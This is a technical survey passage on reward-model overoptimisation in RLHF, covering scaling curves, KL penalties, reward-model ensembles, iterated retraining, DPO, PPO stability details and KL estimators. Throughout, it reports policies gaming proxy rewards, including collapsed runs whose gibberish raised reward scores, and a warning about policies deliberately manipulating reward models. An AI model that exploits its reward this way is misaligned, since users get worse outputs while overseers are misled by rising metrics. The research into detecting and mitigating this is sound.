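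$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gold reward, scaled so that the original policy scores 0 and gold scores have a variance of 1. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty coefficient. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
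| Slope | $\alpha - 2\beta d$ | $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$ |
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha / 2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $\alpha / \beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, a KL of 4, which takes about 147 samples. It falls to 0.66 at 60,000 samples. Losing the whole gain would take a KL of 16, or about 24 million samples, so the compute required usually keeps best-of-n from reaching the worst of the decline.

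PPO has no such protection, since a longer run simply goes further. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, again made up, the peak is at $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$, a KL of about 55. The last column below shows a slightly better reward model, with $\beta = 0.09$:

| KL from the original policy | Gold reward, β = 0.10 | Gold reward, β = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 55 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 106 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
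| 200 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.61 |

Cutting $\beta$ by a tenth raises the peak by about a quarter and nearly doubles the KL at which it occurs.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with 60,000, and it still fit. The reinforcement-learning curve has weaker support, and it can't be right very close to $d = 0$ because its slope there is infinite.

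Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean 0. The expected gold score of a response with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold} \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\text{Var}(\text{gold})}{\text{Var}(\text{gold}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy is real, so the gold reward still rises. A fall must have another cause, and Gao and colleagues mostly blame responses outside the range of the training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because that held for every answer in its comparisons, and the policy can then write answers far longer than any of those.

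### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxy reward models did better. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size, and $\beta$ fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the number of parameters grew.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Gao and colleagues checked whether the small sets simply gave too few training steps. Validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, compared with 0.693 for guessing. One pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The additional data also raised the gold reward substantially, but repeated passes did not improve it.

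A larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion one and so gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, so this evidence is thin, and they warn that their curves might not hold for a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model.

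PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. They looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

### The KL penalty as a stopping rule

Gao and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty protects true quality by varying its coefficient, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward, their measure of true quality, was the same for every coefficient, although the proxy reward was higher with a penalty. They concluded that the penalty acts like early stopping, but added that the result could be particularly sensitive to other settings.

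Early stopping is worth having when nobody can see the gold reward. In their runs the proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$. Suppose it grows as $0.4d$, and write $\beta_{\text{KL}}$ for the penalty coefficient. The policy then maximises

$$0.4\,d - \beta_{\text{KL}}\, d^2, \qquad \text{which peaks at} \quad d = \frac{0.2}{\beta_{\text{KL}}}$$

Putting these distances into the made-up curve with $\beta = 0.10$ gives:

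| Penalty coefficient | KL where the run settles | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 25 | 2 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 4 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 8 | 0.01 |

Nothing in the proxy column warns an engineer against the last row.

Later experiments also suggest that a KL penalty can stop the decline but is hard to set. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which significantly reduced the final gold reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used a coefficient of 0.01 in a summarisation run, and the gold reward still peaked at a KL of about 100 and then declined. With a coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed. These results concern where a run ends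 up, so they don't establish whether the penalty can ever raise the gold reward at a given KL.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, looked at how strictly the coefficient governs the stopping point. If training ran to its theoretical optimum, the final policy would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta_{\text{KL}}\big)$$

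The policy's response to a small change in reward should then be approximately inversely proportional to the coefficient. They made a reward model give higher scores to headers, bold text and lists, and trained with coefficients of 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01. The extra formatting levelled off at 7.4, 6.0 and 3.9 elements per response, respectively. Quadrupling the coefficient roughly halved the effect instead of cutting it to a quarter. The early rate of change hardly depended on the coefficient.

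They conjecture that training itself contains a hidden penalty, worth about 0.0065 in this experiment. The idea is shaky, because a second test gave 0.0029 after another increase in the reward for formatting and found none after a decrease. Gao and colleagues had noticed something similar with PPO, whose limit on each update also slowed the growth of KL. This limit led to less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty did, and they couldn't explain why.

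Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that the penalty also restricts the policy more than necessary, because it applies to every change in token probabilities, including harmless ones. They penalise responses whose internal representations in the reward model are far from those of the fine-tuned model's responses.

### Ensembles and the errors their members share

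A penalty can only choose a point on the curve. To raise the curve itself, engineers need a reward that is harder to exploit, and several reward models together may provide one. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data, with different random starting values for the scoring layer and a different data order. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. A made-up example shows how the rules differ:

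| Scores from the five models | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In the second row, one model has made a large error. The plain average still ranks that response above the one in the first row, but the two cautious rules don't.

The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. Coste and colleagues also flipped a quarter of the labels in one version to imitate disagreement between raters. With best-of-n and 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The cautious rules showed no overoptimisation with clean or noisy labels, but the average showed some with noisy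 labels.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance, while a single reward model needed a coefficient twenty times as large. The proxy reward models were trained for five epochs, whereas OpenAI used one, so some of the gain may come from averaging out overfitting that shorter training would have avoided.

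Every ensemble has the weakness shown in the third row of the table. If all five models overrate the same response, their scores agree, so the variance is zero and no rule can help. According to Ono and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2024) that the policy still exploits a misleading feature when every member of the ensemble rewards it. Coste and colleagues' five models started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same comparisons, so they probably shared many errors.

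Ono and colleagues' own comparison is less kind to ensembles. They used three reward models with the variance rule, and made each one smaller so that the ensemble had about the capacity of the single model. The figures are the percentage of responses that a gold model preferred to a reference answer:

| Task and policy | One reward model | Three smaller ones |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Pythia 1B | 21.0 | 6.1 |
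| Summarisation, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Summarisation, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| Summarisation, Qwen2.5 3B | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.3 | 46.9 |

The ensemble lost on every summarisation task but won on both instruction tasks. It did worst with Pythia 1B, and still lost there when the reward models were larger. Coste and colleagues had also trained on instructions, so the benefit of an ensemble may depend on the task.

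Five full reward models also take a lot of memory. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that needs less, with three scoring layers on top of one shared network. With a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this design reached about the same gold reward as three separate reward models. However, the scoring layers share all the features below them, so they may be even more likely to make the same errors.

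### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Another way to raise the curve is to collect new comparisons on what the policy now writes, train a new reward model on them and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would predict. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ don't change, the total is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

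The gain over a single round of the same length is $\beta d \log k$. The highest achievable gold reward is $k$ times as high because each round can reach its own peak. In the example with a peak of 0.74, four rounds would reach about 2.96.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model 7 billion. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps. The penalty coefficient was 0.0001, a hundredth of the low end of the usual range, so little besides the quality of the reward constrained the policy.

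The reward models became more robust and the gold reward rose, but for most methods the improvements shrank after the third round. The formula predicts equal improvements, so at least one of its assumptions failed. Slight overoptimisation remained in every variant after four rounds.

Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. This is probably partly because it provided more data, about 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000 by the fourth round. Gao and colleagues' models had learned almost nothing from fewer than 2,000.

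The policy's starting point also mattered. Restarting every round from the original fine-tuned model was reliable but lost earlier progress. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even with a better reward model.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It turns round the formula for the optimal policy, so that the reward becomes

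$$r(x,y) = \beta_{\text{KL}} \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels the last term, because both responses answer the same prompt. The loss then depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the two responses, so computing it requires no rollouts.

This doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafailov and colleagues, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Larger models were beyond the project's computing budget. All three methods overoptimised, with consistent trends across KL budgets. The policy still learns from a limited set of comparisons, and raising the probability of preferred responses can shift probability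 towards responses that nobody compared.

### Advantages with a doubtful sign

Ono and colleagues argue that much overoptimisation comes from advantages with the wrong sign, which make bad responses more likely. Their method, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to advantages whose sign seems easy to flip.

Write $h$ for the list of features that the reward model's final weights add up to a score. For response $j$ in a group, the smallest change to those weights that could flip the sign of the advantage $A_j$ is

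$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar{h} \rVert}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average feature list in the group. The update multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, with $\epsilon$ the size of error to guard against. Take two responses that both have an advantage of 0.5. If the features of one lie at a distance of 2 from the average, $\Delta_j$ is 0.25, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the weight is 0.6. If the other lies at a distance of 10, $\Delta_j$ is 0.05 and the weight is −1. A high score from an unusual response therefore counts *against* it.

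The method sets $\epsilon$ afresh for each batch so that a chosen share of responses gets a negative weight. That share was 40% in a test with Pythia 1B, which is a lot of updates to reverse on suspicion. The results are nevertheless good. The starting point for comparison is Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation:

| Task and policy | Before RL | Dr.GRPO | SignCert-PO |
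|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| Summarisation, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| Summarisation, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
| Summarisation, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

On the instruction tasks, ordinary training left both policies worse than before reinforcement learning. Both improved with SignCert-PO, although the 3-billion-parameter model's gain was smaller than the spread between random seeds. On summarisation with Qwen2.5 1.5B, another method, BSPO, scored 78.3, well ahead of the rest.

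SignCert-PO seems to raise the gold-reward curve as well as choose a better stopping point, because its final gold reward on summarisation was higher than the best Dr.GRPO reached at any time. It adds almost no time per step. It still needs a KL penalty, and with a coefficient of 0.001 it collapsed too. Its advantage was largest when preference data was scarce. All these numbers call for caution because Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings using the gold model's scores, and a real project has no gold model.

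### A reward model that reads the policy's hidden states

Retraining the whole reward model at every step takes too much compute, so Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update only a small part of it. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states (the internal numbers that the policy computes while processing a response). An added attention layer extracts useful information from these states and combines it with the reward model's own features.

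After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a new comparison. It trains the attention layer and the scoring layer on these pairs and leaves the rest of the reward model frozen. Part of the loss pushes the scores of responses to the same prompt further apart. No person labels the pairs, so the new comparisons depend on the reward model's existing scoring.

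Huang and colleagues tested R2M with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response with the average of the others to the same prompt. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 34.5% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, and from 21.9% to 24.8% with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. On summarisation, a third model's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6% with Llama and to 77.4% with Qwen.

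The hidden states seem to matter. Replacing them with random noise brought Llama down to 25.4%, below ordinary RLOO. Updating the scoring layer without them gave 31.0%, and on summarisation that version reached 66.9%, worse than no update.

It is less clear that R2M prevents overoptimisation. Policies trained with it moved further from the reference model and still won more comparisons, which is encouraging. But final win rates can't show whether quality peaked earlier, and Huang and colleagues don't track a gold reward through training in their main results. If the reward model already gives a bad habit high scores, training it on its own rankings could raise those scores further.

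### Forecasting an edit before the run

Engineers who notice a bad habit usually edit the reward model and then have to train a policy to find out whether the edit worked. Wang and colleagues' forecasting method needs only samples from the current policy and scores from the old and new reward models. For a feature $f$, such as the number of headers, the predicted change is

$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}_x(f,\ r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big]$$

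The covariance is positive if responses with more of the feature gain more from the edit than other responses to the same prompt. The constant $\kappa$ sets the overall size. If four responses have 0, 0, 10 and 10 headers, and the edit changes their scores by 0.2, 0, −0.4 and −0.2, the covariance is −1, so the forecast is fewer headers.

The test used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy that had already learned obvious formatting habits in training, with an average of about 16 headers and bold passages and 15 list markers per response. Wang and colleagues built eight reward models that differed in how much they rewarded headers, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources, plus an unchanged control. With six starting policies, the experiment had 54 runs of 200 steps each. The researchers fixed every forecast beforehand.

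The analysis excluded two of the eight arms, under a rule set in advance, because their responses grew too long. Across the other six, the method gave 20 forecasts whose direction was the same for every starting policy, and all 20 were right. It explained 82% of the change in headers, lists and length. A simpler method, which deletes a feature and measures the drop in score, explained 50%. It missed most of the change in length because length cannot be deleted from a response. When the edit was a switch to a better reward model, the covariance explained 66%.

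Forecasting true quality was harder. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between proxy and gold reward. Early in training, the forecast ranked the edits almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but by the end of the 200 steps the correlation had fallen to −0.77. An engineer who judged these edits by a 30-step trial would have picked the wrong ones. The three switches to better reward models kept their order throughout.

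The policies moved furthest from their starting point after edits that reduced the reward for headers, the obvious fix when a policy writes too many. A follow-up test confirmed the extra movement but did not confirm that it lowers the gold reward. Wang and colleagues advise tracking the KL divergence after such an edit and repeating the forecast at a later checkpoint, since they can't yet predict from the start how the incentives will change.

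## Reproducing OpenAI's summarisation model: the settings that keep PPO stable

Two years before InstructGPT, OpenAI used RLHF to train a model that summarises Reddit posts. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt that project with open models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), and published the code, the trained models and the failed runs. Summarisation suits this kind of reproduction because summaries are short, so training takes little compute, and because bad ones are fairly easy to recognise.

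The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. Supervised fine-tuning made one pass over 116,722 posts with human-written summaries, and reward-model training made one pass over 92,858 comparisons. PPO then generated a million summaries and trained on the reward model's scores, so it went through the posts more than eight times. All three stages used a learning rate of 0.000003, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good value at each stage.

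Larger models did better, and GPT-3.5, used as the judge, chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries over the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also beat a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. The PPO models' summaries were longer than those of the fine-tuned models, and their win rate rose with length, which may partly reflect GPT-3.5's bias towards longer summaries. They still won when the team compared summaries of similar length.

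The paper lists 25 details, many of them from OpenAI's old code. Reward whitening is the only one the team tested by running PPO with and without it. The details work in combination, but the paper provides little evidence of how much each one contributes.

### Teaching the model to stop

A summary ends with a special end-of-text token. Summaries in a batch differ in length, so the code pads the shorter ones and ignores the padding during training. Many programs reuse the end-of-text token as padding, so they ignore the real ending too, and the model never learns to stop. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues avoided this by using a separate padding token.

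The reward also depends on the end-of-text token, because reward-model training only adjusts the score at that token. Scores at other positions are meaningless, and in these models they were almost always negative. A summary that reaches the 53-token limit without an end-of-text token has no valid score, so the code gives it a fixed score of −1.

Giving a summary that never ends a score of −1 penalises it only if finished summaries score higher. OpenAI shifts the rewards so that human-written summaries average 0. Without that shift, typical scores could be −5, and a summary that never ended would gain 4 points. The reproduction applied the shift too, but it prevents this only on average, not for every post. In one published example, the largest reward model gave a human summary −1.7 and a fine-tuned model's summary −3.4, so an unfinished summary of that post would have scored higher than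 both.

### Dropout, whitening and the optimiser

With dropout on, the stored probability of a token differs from the one PPO computes during the update, even when the weights are the same. If a token's log-probability is −1.00 the first time and −0.75 the second, the importance ratio is $e^{0.25} \approx 1.28$, which is outside the clip range of 0.8 to 1.2. The same noise affects the KL penalty. The reproduction turned dropout off in all three stages.

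Advantage whitening puts the advantages in a batch on a standard scale:

$$\tilde{A}_t = \frac{\hat{A}_t - \text{mean}(\hat{A})}{\text{std}(\hat{A})}$$

Whitening turns advantages of 1, 2, 3 and 6 into −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. All four tokens did better than the critic expected, but the update lowers the probability of the two weakest. Whitening also makes the size of the update independent of the reward model's units. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 1.4 to 1.9 across the three reward models, so whitening probably helped one learning rate work for all of them.

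Reward whitening scales the rewards by their standard deviation without changing their mean. It led to shorter summaries with a lower win rate. At equal length, policies trained with and without whitening did about equally well, so the team treats it as optional.

The critic began as a copy of the reward model, as in OpenAI's project. This is awkward because the critic has to make sensible predictions at every token, and the reward model has only learned to make one at the end. Zheng and colleagues tested the choice on their 7-billion-parameter models and found that a critic that started from the fine-tuned model converged to similar results. Training the critic on its own first, until its prediction error was close to zero, made PPO more stable.

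The optimiser was AdamW, which moves each weight by roughly

$$\Delta\theta = -\,\text{lr} \cdot \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}$$

where $m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $v$ a running average of its square, and lr the learning rate. The small constant $\varepsilon$ was 0.00001, a thousand times the usual default. For a weight whose gradient stays near 0.000001, the default gives almost a full step, while the larger value gives about a tenth of one. A larger $\varepsilon$ therefore damps the weights with the faintest gradients, which may be mostly noise.

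Each batch had 512 summaries, and PPO went over it four times without dividing it into minibatches. Training used about 1,950 batches, which gave about 7,800 updates. The probability ratio between the new and old policies is 1 throughout the first pass over a batch, so clipping can only take effect in the other three. The KL coefficient was 0.05.

### Collapse behind a rising reward

Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs failed. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, and their summaries beat the human ones in less than 20% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5. The policy had started to produce long strings of words without spaces, yet the penalised reward was higher than in the successful runs. With a coefficient of 0.05, a KL of 85 subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, about two and a half standard deviations of that reward model's scores, but the policy's text raised the reward model's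 score by more than that.

PPO was maximising the reward it was given, so the problem seems to be the reward model. The 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on about 40% of comparisons, which is worse than chance, while the larger ones agreed on 73% and 77%.

After their own plain PPO run had collapsed behind a rising reward, Zheng and colleagues looked for measurements that would expose this without human raters. They compared healthy and failed PPO runs against a learned reward model:

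| Measurement | In a collapsing run |
|---|---|
| Average reward | keeps rising |
| Training loss | converges smoothly |
| KL divergence from the reference model | rises |
| Response length | rises |
| Perplexity | falls |
| Spread of rewards | grows a long tail |

Perplexity measures how uncertain the policy is about its own tokens. A value of 2 means the policy is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Falling perplexity together with longer responses suggests that the policy has settled into one pattern. Neither change is proof, because both measures also changed early in every variant Zheng and colleagues tried, including the stable ones.

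They then tested the usual remedies:

| Change to PPO | Result |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation | no clear effect |
| Normalising and clipping rewards | stable for a while |
| Normalising and clipping advantages | similar, but harder to tune |
| Different clip ranges for the importance ratio | little effect |
| KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 | lasting stability |
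| Entropy bonus | lasting stability, but only with exact settings |
| Starting from a model without supervised fine-tuning | severe loss of language ability |

PPO-max normalises and clips the rewards using the mean and variance of past rewards, then adds the KL penalty. It trains the critic before PPO begins, clips the critic's loss and the gradients, keeps only a small store of recent responses, and mixes in some pretraining text. Training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts about harmful requests, raters preferred the PPO-max model's answers in 62% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 5%. On ordinary requests for help, the figures were 44% and 30%.

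The KL penalty seems to have contributed most to stability. Anthropic had seen no significant effect with a coefficient of 0.001, but 0.05 is fifty times as large, so the results conflict less than they appear to. Zheng and colleagues worked with models of about one size, stopped many of the comparisons early, and say they prioritised stability over the best final quality.

### Entropy, value clipping and gradient clipping

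Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_{v} \pi(v) \log \pi(v)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. An entropy bonus adds a multiple of $H$ to the objective, so that the policy keeps trying alternatives. The trouble is that entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, which would produce gibberish. The KL divergence contains the same term plus a second one:

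$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi) - \sum_{v} \pi(v) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)$$

A KL penalty rewards entropy, as an entropy bonus does, but it also penalizes the policy for tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability. The entropy bonus lacks this penalty, which probably explains why Zheng and colleagues found it so fragile. They had to cap the bonus, and changing the cap by 10% made a stable run collapse. They recommend the KL penalty instead.

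Value clipping does for the critic roughly what ratio clipping does for the policy. The loss is

$$L_V = \max\Big[(V - \hat{R})^2,\ \big(\text{clip}(V,\, V_{\text{old}} - \epsilon,\, V_{\text{old}} + \epsilon) - \hat{R}\big)^2\Big]$$

where $V$ is the new prediction, $V_{\text{old}}$ the prediction when the policy wrote the response, and $\hat{R}$ the estimated reward still to come. Suppose $V_{\text{old}} = 0$, $\hat{R} = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the reproduction's setting. Once $V$ reaches 0.5, the unclipped error is 2.25 and the clipped one 3.24. The larger counts, and it no longer depends on $V$, so the critic stops learning from that token until the next batch.

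A clip range of 0.2 limits a unitless ratio for the policy, but for the critic it limits how far the value estimate can move in reward points. The same setting is therefore stricter when the reward model's scores are more spread out. Zheng and colleagues found that value clipping interfered with changes to the advantages, and they advise against combining several such adjustments.

Gradient clipping limits the size of the whole update. If the gradient $g$ is longer than a threshold $c$, the code multiplies it by $c/\lVert g \rVert$. With a threshold of 1, a gradient of length 5 has every component divided by 5, so its direction stays the same. This guards against a single bad batch. Zheng and colleagues found little difference between thresholds and left clipping on. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) similarly reports that removing gradient clipping didn't change the slope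 of its fitted learning curve for very small models.

### KL in the reward or in the loss

The reproduction and PPO-max both put the KL penalty in the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. These placements are not interchangeable, and how they differ depends on how the code estimates the KL divergence.

An exact KL divergence would need a sum over every possible response. Training code uses only the tokens that the policy actually sampled. Write $u = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the log-ratio of one sampled token. The three common estimators are

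$$k_1 = u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}u^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-u} - 1 + u$$

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, then $u = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. So $k_1$ is 0.69, $k_2$ is 0.69² / 2 = 0.24, and $k_3$ is 0.5 − 1 + 0.69 = 0.19. Other tokens give very different results:

| Policy | Reference | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
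| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.41 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 6.2 | 19.3 | 5.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | −6.2 | 19.3 | 493 |

The first two rows can describe a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, each with a probability of 0.5 under the policy. The true divergence is then 0.144. Averaging over the two tokens gives 0.144 for both $k_1$ and $k_3$, but 0.161 for $k_2$, because $k_2$ is biased. Many engineers prefer $k_3$ to $k_1$ because $k_3$ is never negative and is usually less noisy. However, as the last row shows, $k_3$ becomes very large when the policy samples a token that it has made far less likely than the reference model does.

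An unbiased estimate of the divergence can still produce a biased gradient. Changing the weights changes both the estimator's value and the responses that the policy samples, so the full gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[k] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big]}_{\text{in the reward}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta k\big]}_{\text{in the loss}}$$

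Putting the estimator in the reward produces only the first part of the gradient, while putting it in the loss produces only the second. For $k_1$ the second part averages to zero, so $k_1$ gives the right gradient in the reward but only noise in the loss.

The two-token vocabulary makes the sizes easy to see. Let $a$ be the policy's log-odds for token A, so that $\pi_\theta(A) = \sigma(a)$. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.25. The table shows the slope with respect to $a$. Training moves $a$ against the slope, so a positive value lowers the probability of A.

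| Estimator and place | Policy gives A 0.5 | Policy gives A 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True KL divergence | 0.275 | −0.099 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.275 | −0.099 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.275 | −0.099 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.250 | −0.150 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.025 | 0.051 |

The bottom right cell has the wrong sign. The policy already gives A too little probability, and putting $k_3$ in the reward lowers it further. As A gets rarer, $k_3$ grows, and so does the penalty whenever the policy samples A. When the policy gives A a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gives it 0.5, a coefficient of 0.05 subtracts about 25 from the reward for one token, in a task where the reward for a correct answer is 1.

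Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the KL estimators $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss, using Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The rewards came from automatic checks of maths answers, and the KL coefficients ranged from 0.05 to 1. With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient. With $k_1$ in the loss, training was unstable at some coefficients for Qwen and at most for Llama. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss.

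GRPO puts $k_3$ in the loss, which is biased but fairly harmless. Shah and colleagues show that its gradient is that of a different divergence, the *forward* KL, at each token, which is why it points in the right direction in the table. But at a coefficient of 0.05, switching from $k_3$ in the loss to $k_1$ in the reward improved Qwen's scores by 6% on maths and 19% on science questions outside the training data, and Llama's by 16% and 4%.

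They left out $k_2$. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the gradient of $k_2$ in the loss is unbiased when the responses come from the current policy, and usually less biased than the gradients of the other estimators when the responses come from an older one. The paper also describes a hybrid that reports the value of $k_3$ but uses the gradient of $k_2$. Any loss term computed token by token misses the effect of choosing a token on how far later tokens will stray from the reference model. A penalty in the reward captures this effect because, with no discount, the penalties on later tokens count towards the advantage of earlier ones.

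### Dropping the critic and the KL term

Many runs since 2025 have avoided these choices by dropping the KL term, along with the critic. A well-known example is DAPO, short for decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimisation. The objective in *DAPO* (2025) is GRPO's without the penalty and with two separate clip bounds:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i} T_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_i\Big)\right]$$

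$G$ is the number of responses to a prompt, and $T_i$ is the length of response $i$. The reward comes from checking the answer. *Walk Before You Run!* (2025) describes the four changes to GRPO and the problems they address, including unstable training and entropy collapse, where the policy stops sampling alternatives.

The higher upper bound is meant to prevent entropy collapse. With the usual bound of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Raising the bound lets rare tokens rise further. Dynamic sampling discards prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong, because they provide no training signal. Filling the batch then requires extra generation.

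DAPO's third change is to divide the summed loss by the total number of tokens, so that every token counts equally. When GRPO averages within each response first, each token of a 100-token answer counts nine times as much as one in a 900-token answer. The last change is a penalty for overlong responses.

Removing the KL term gives the policy more freedom to explore, but *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that it may then drift into incoherent text. Checking the final answer automatically limits that risk on maths problems, since incoherent text rarely ends in the right answer.

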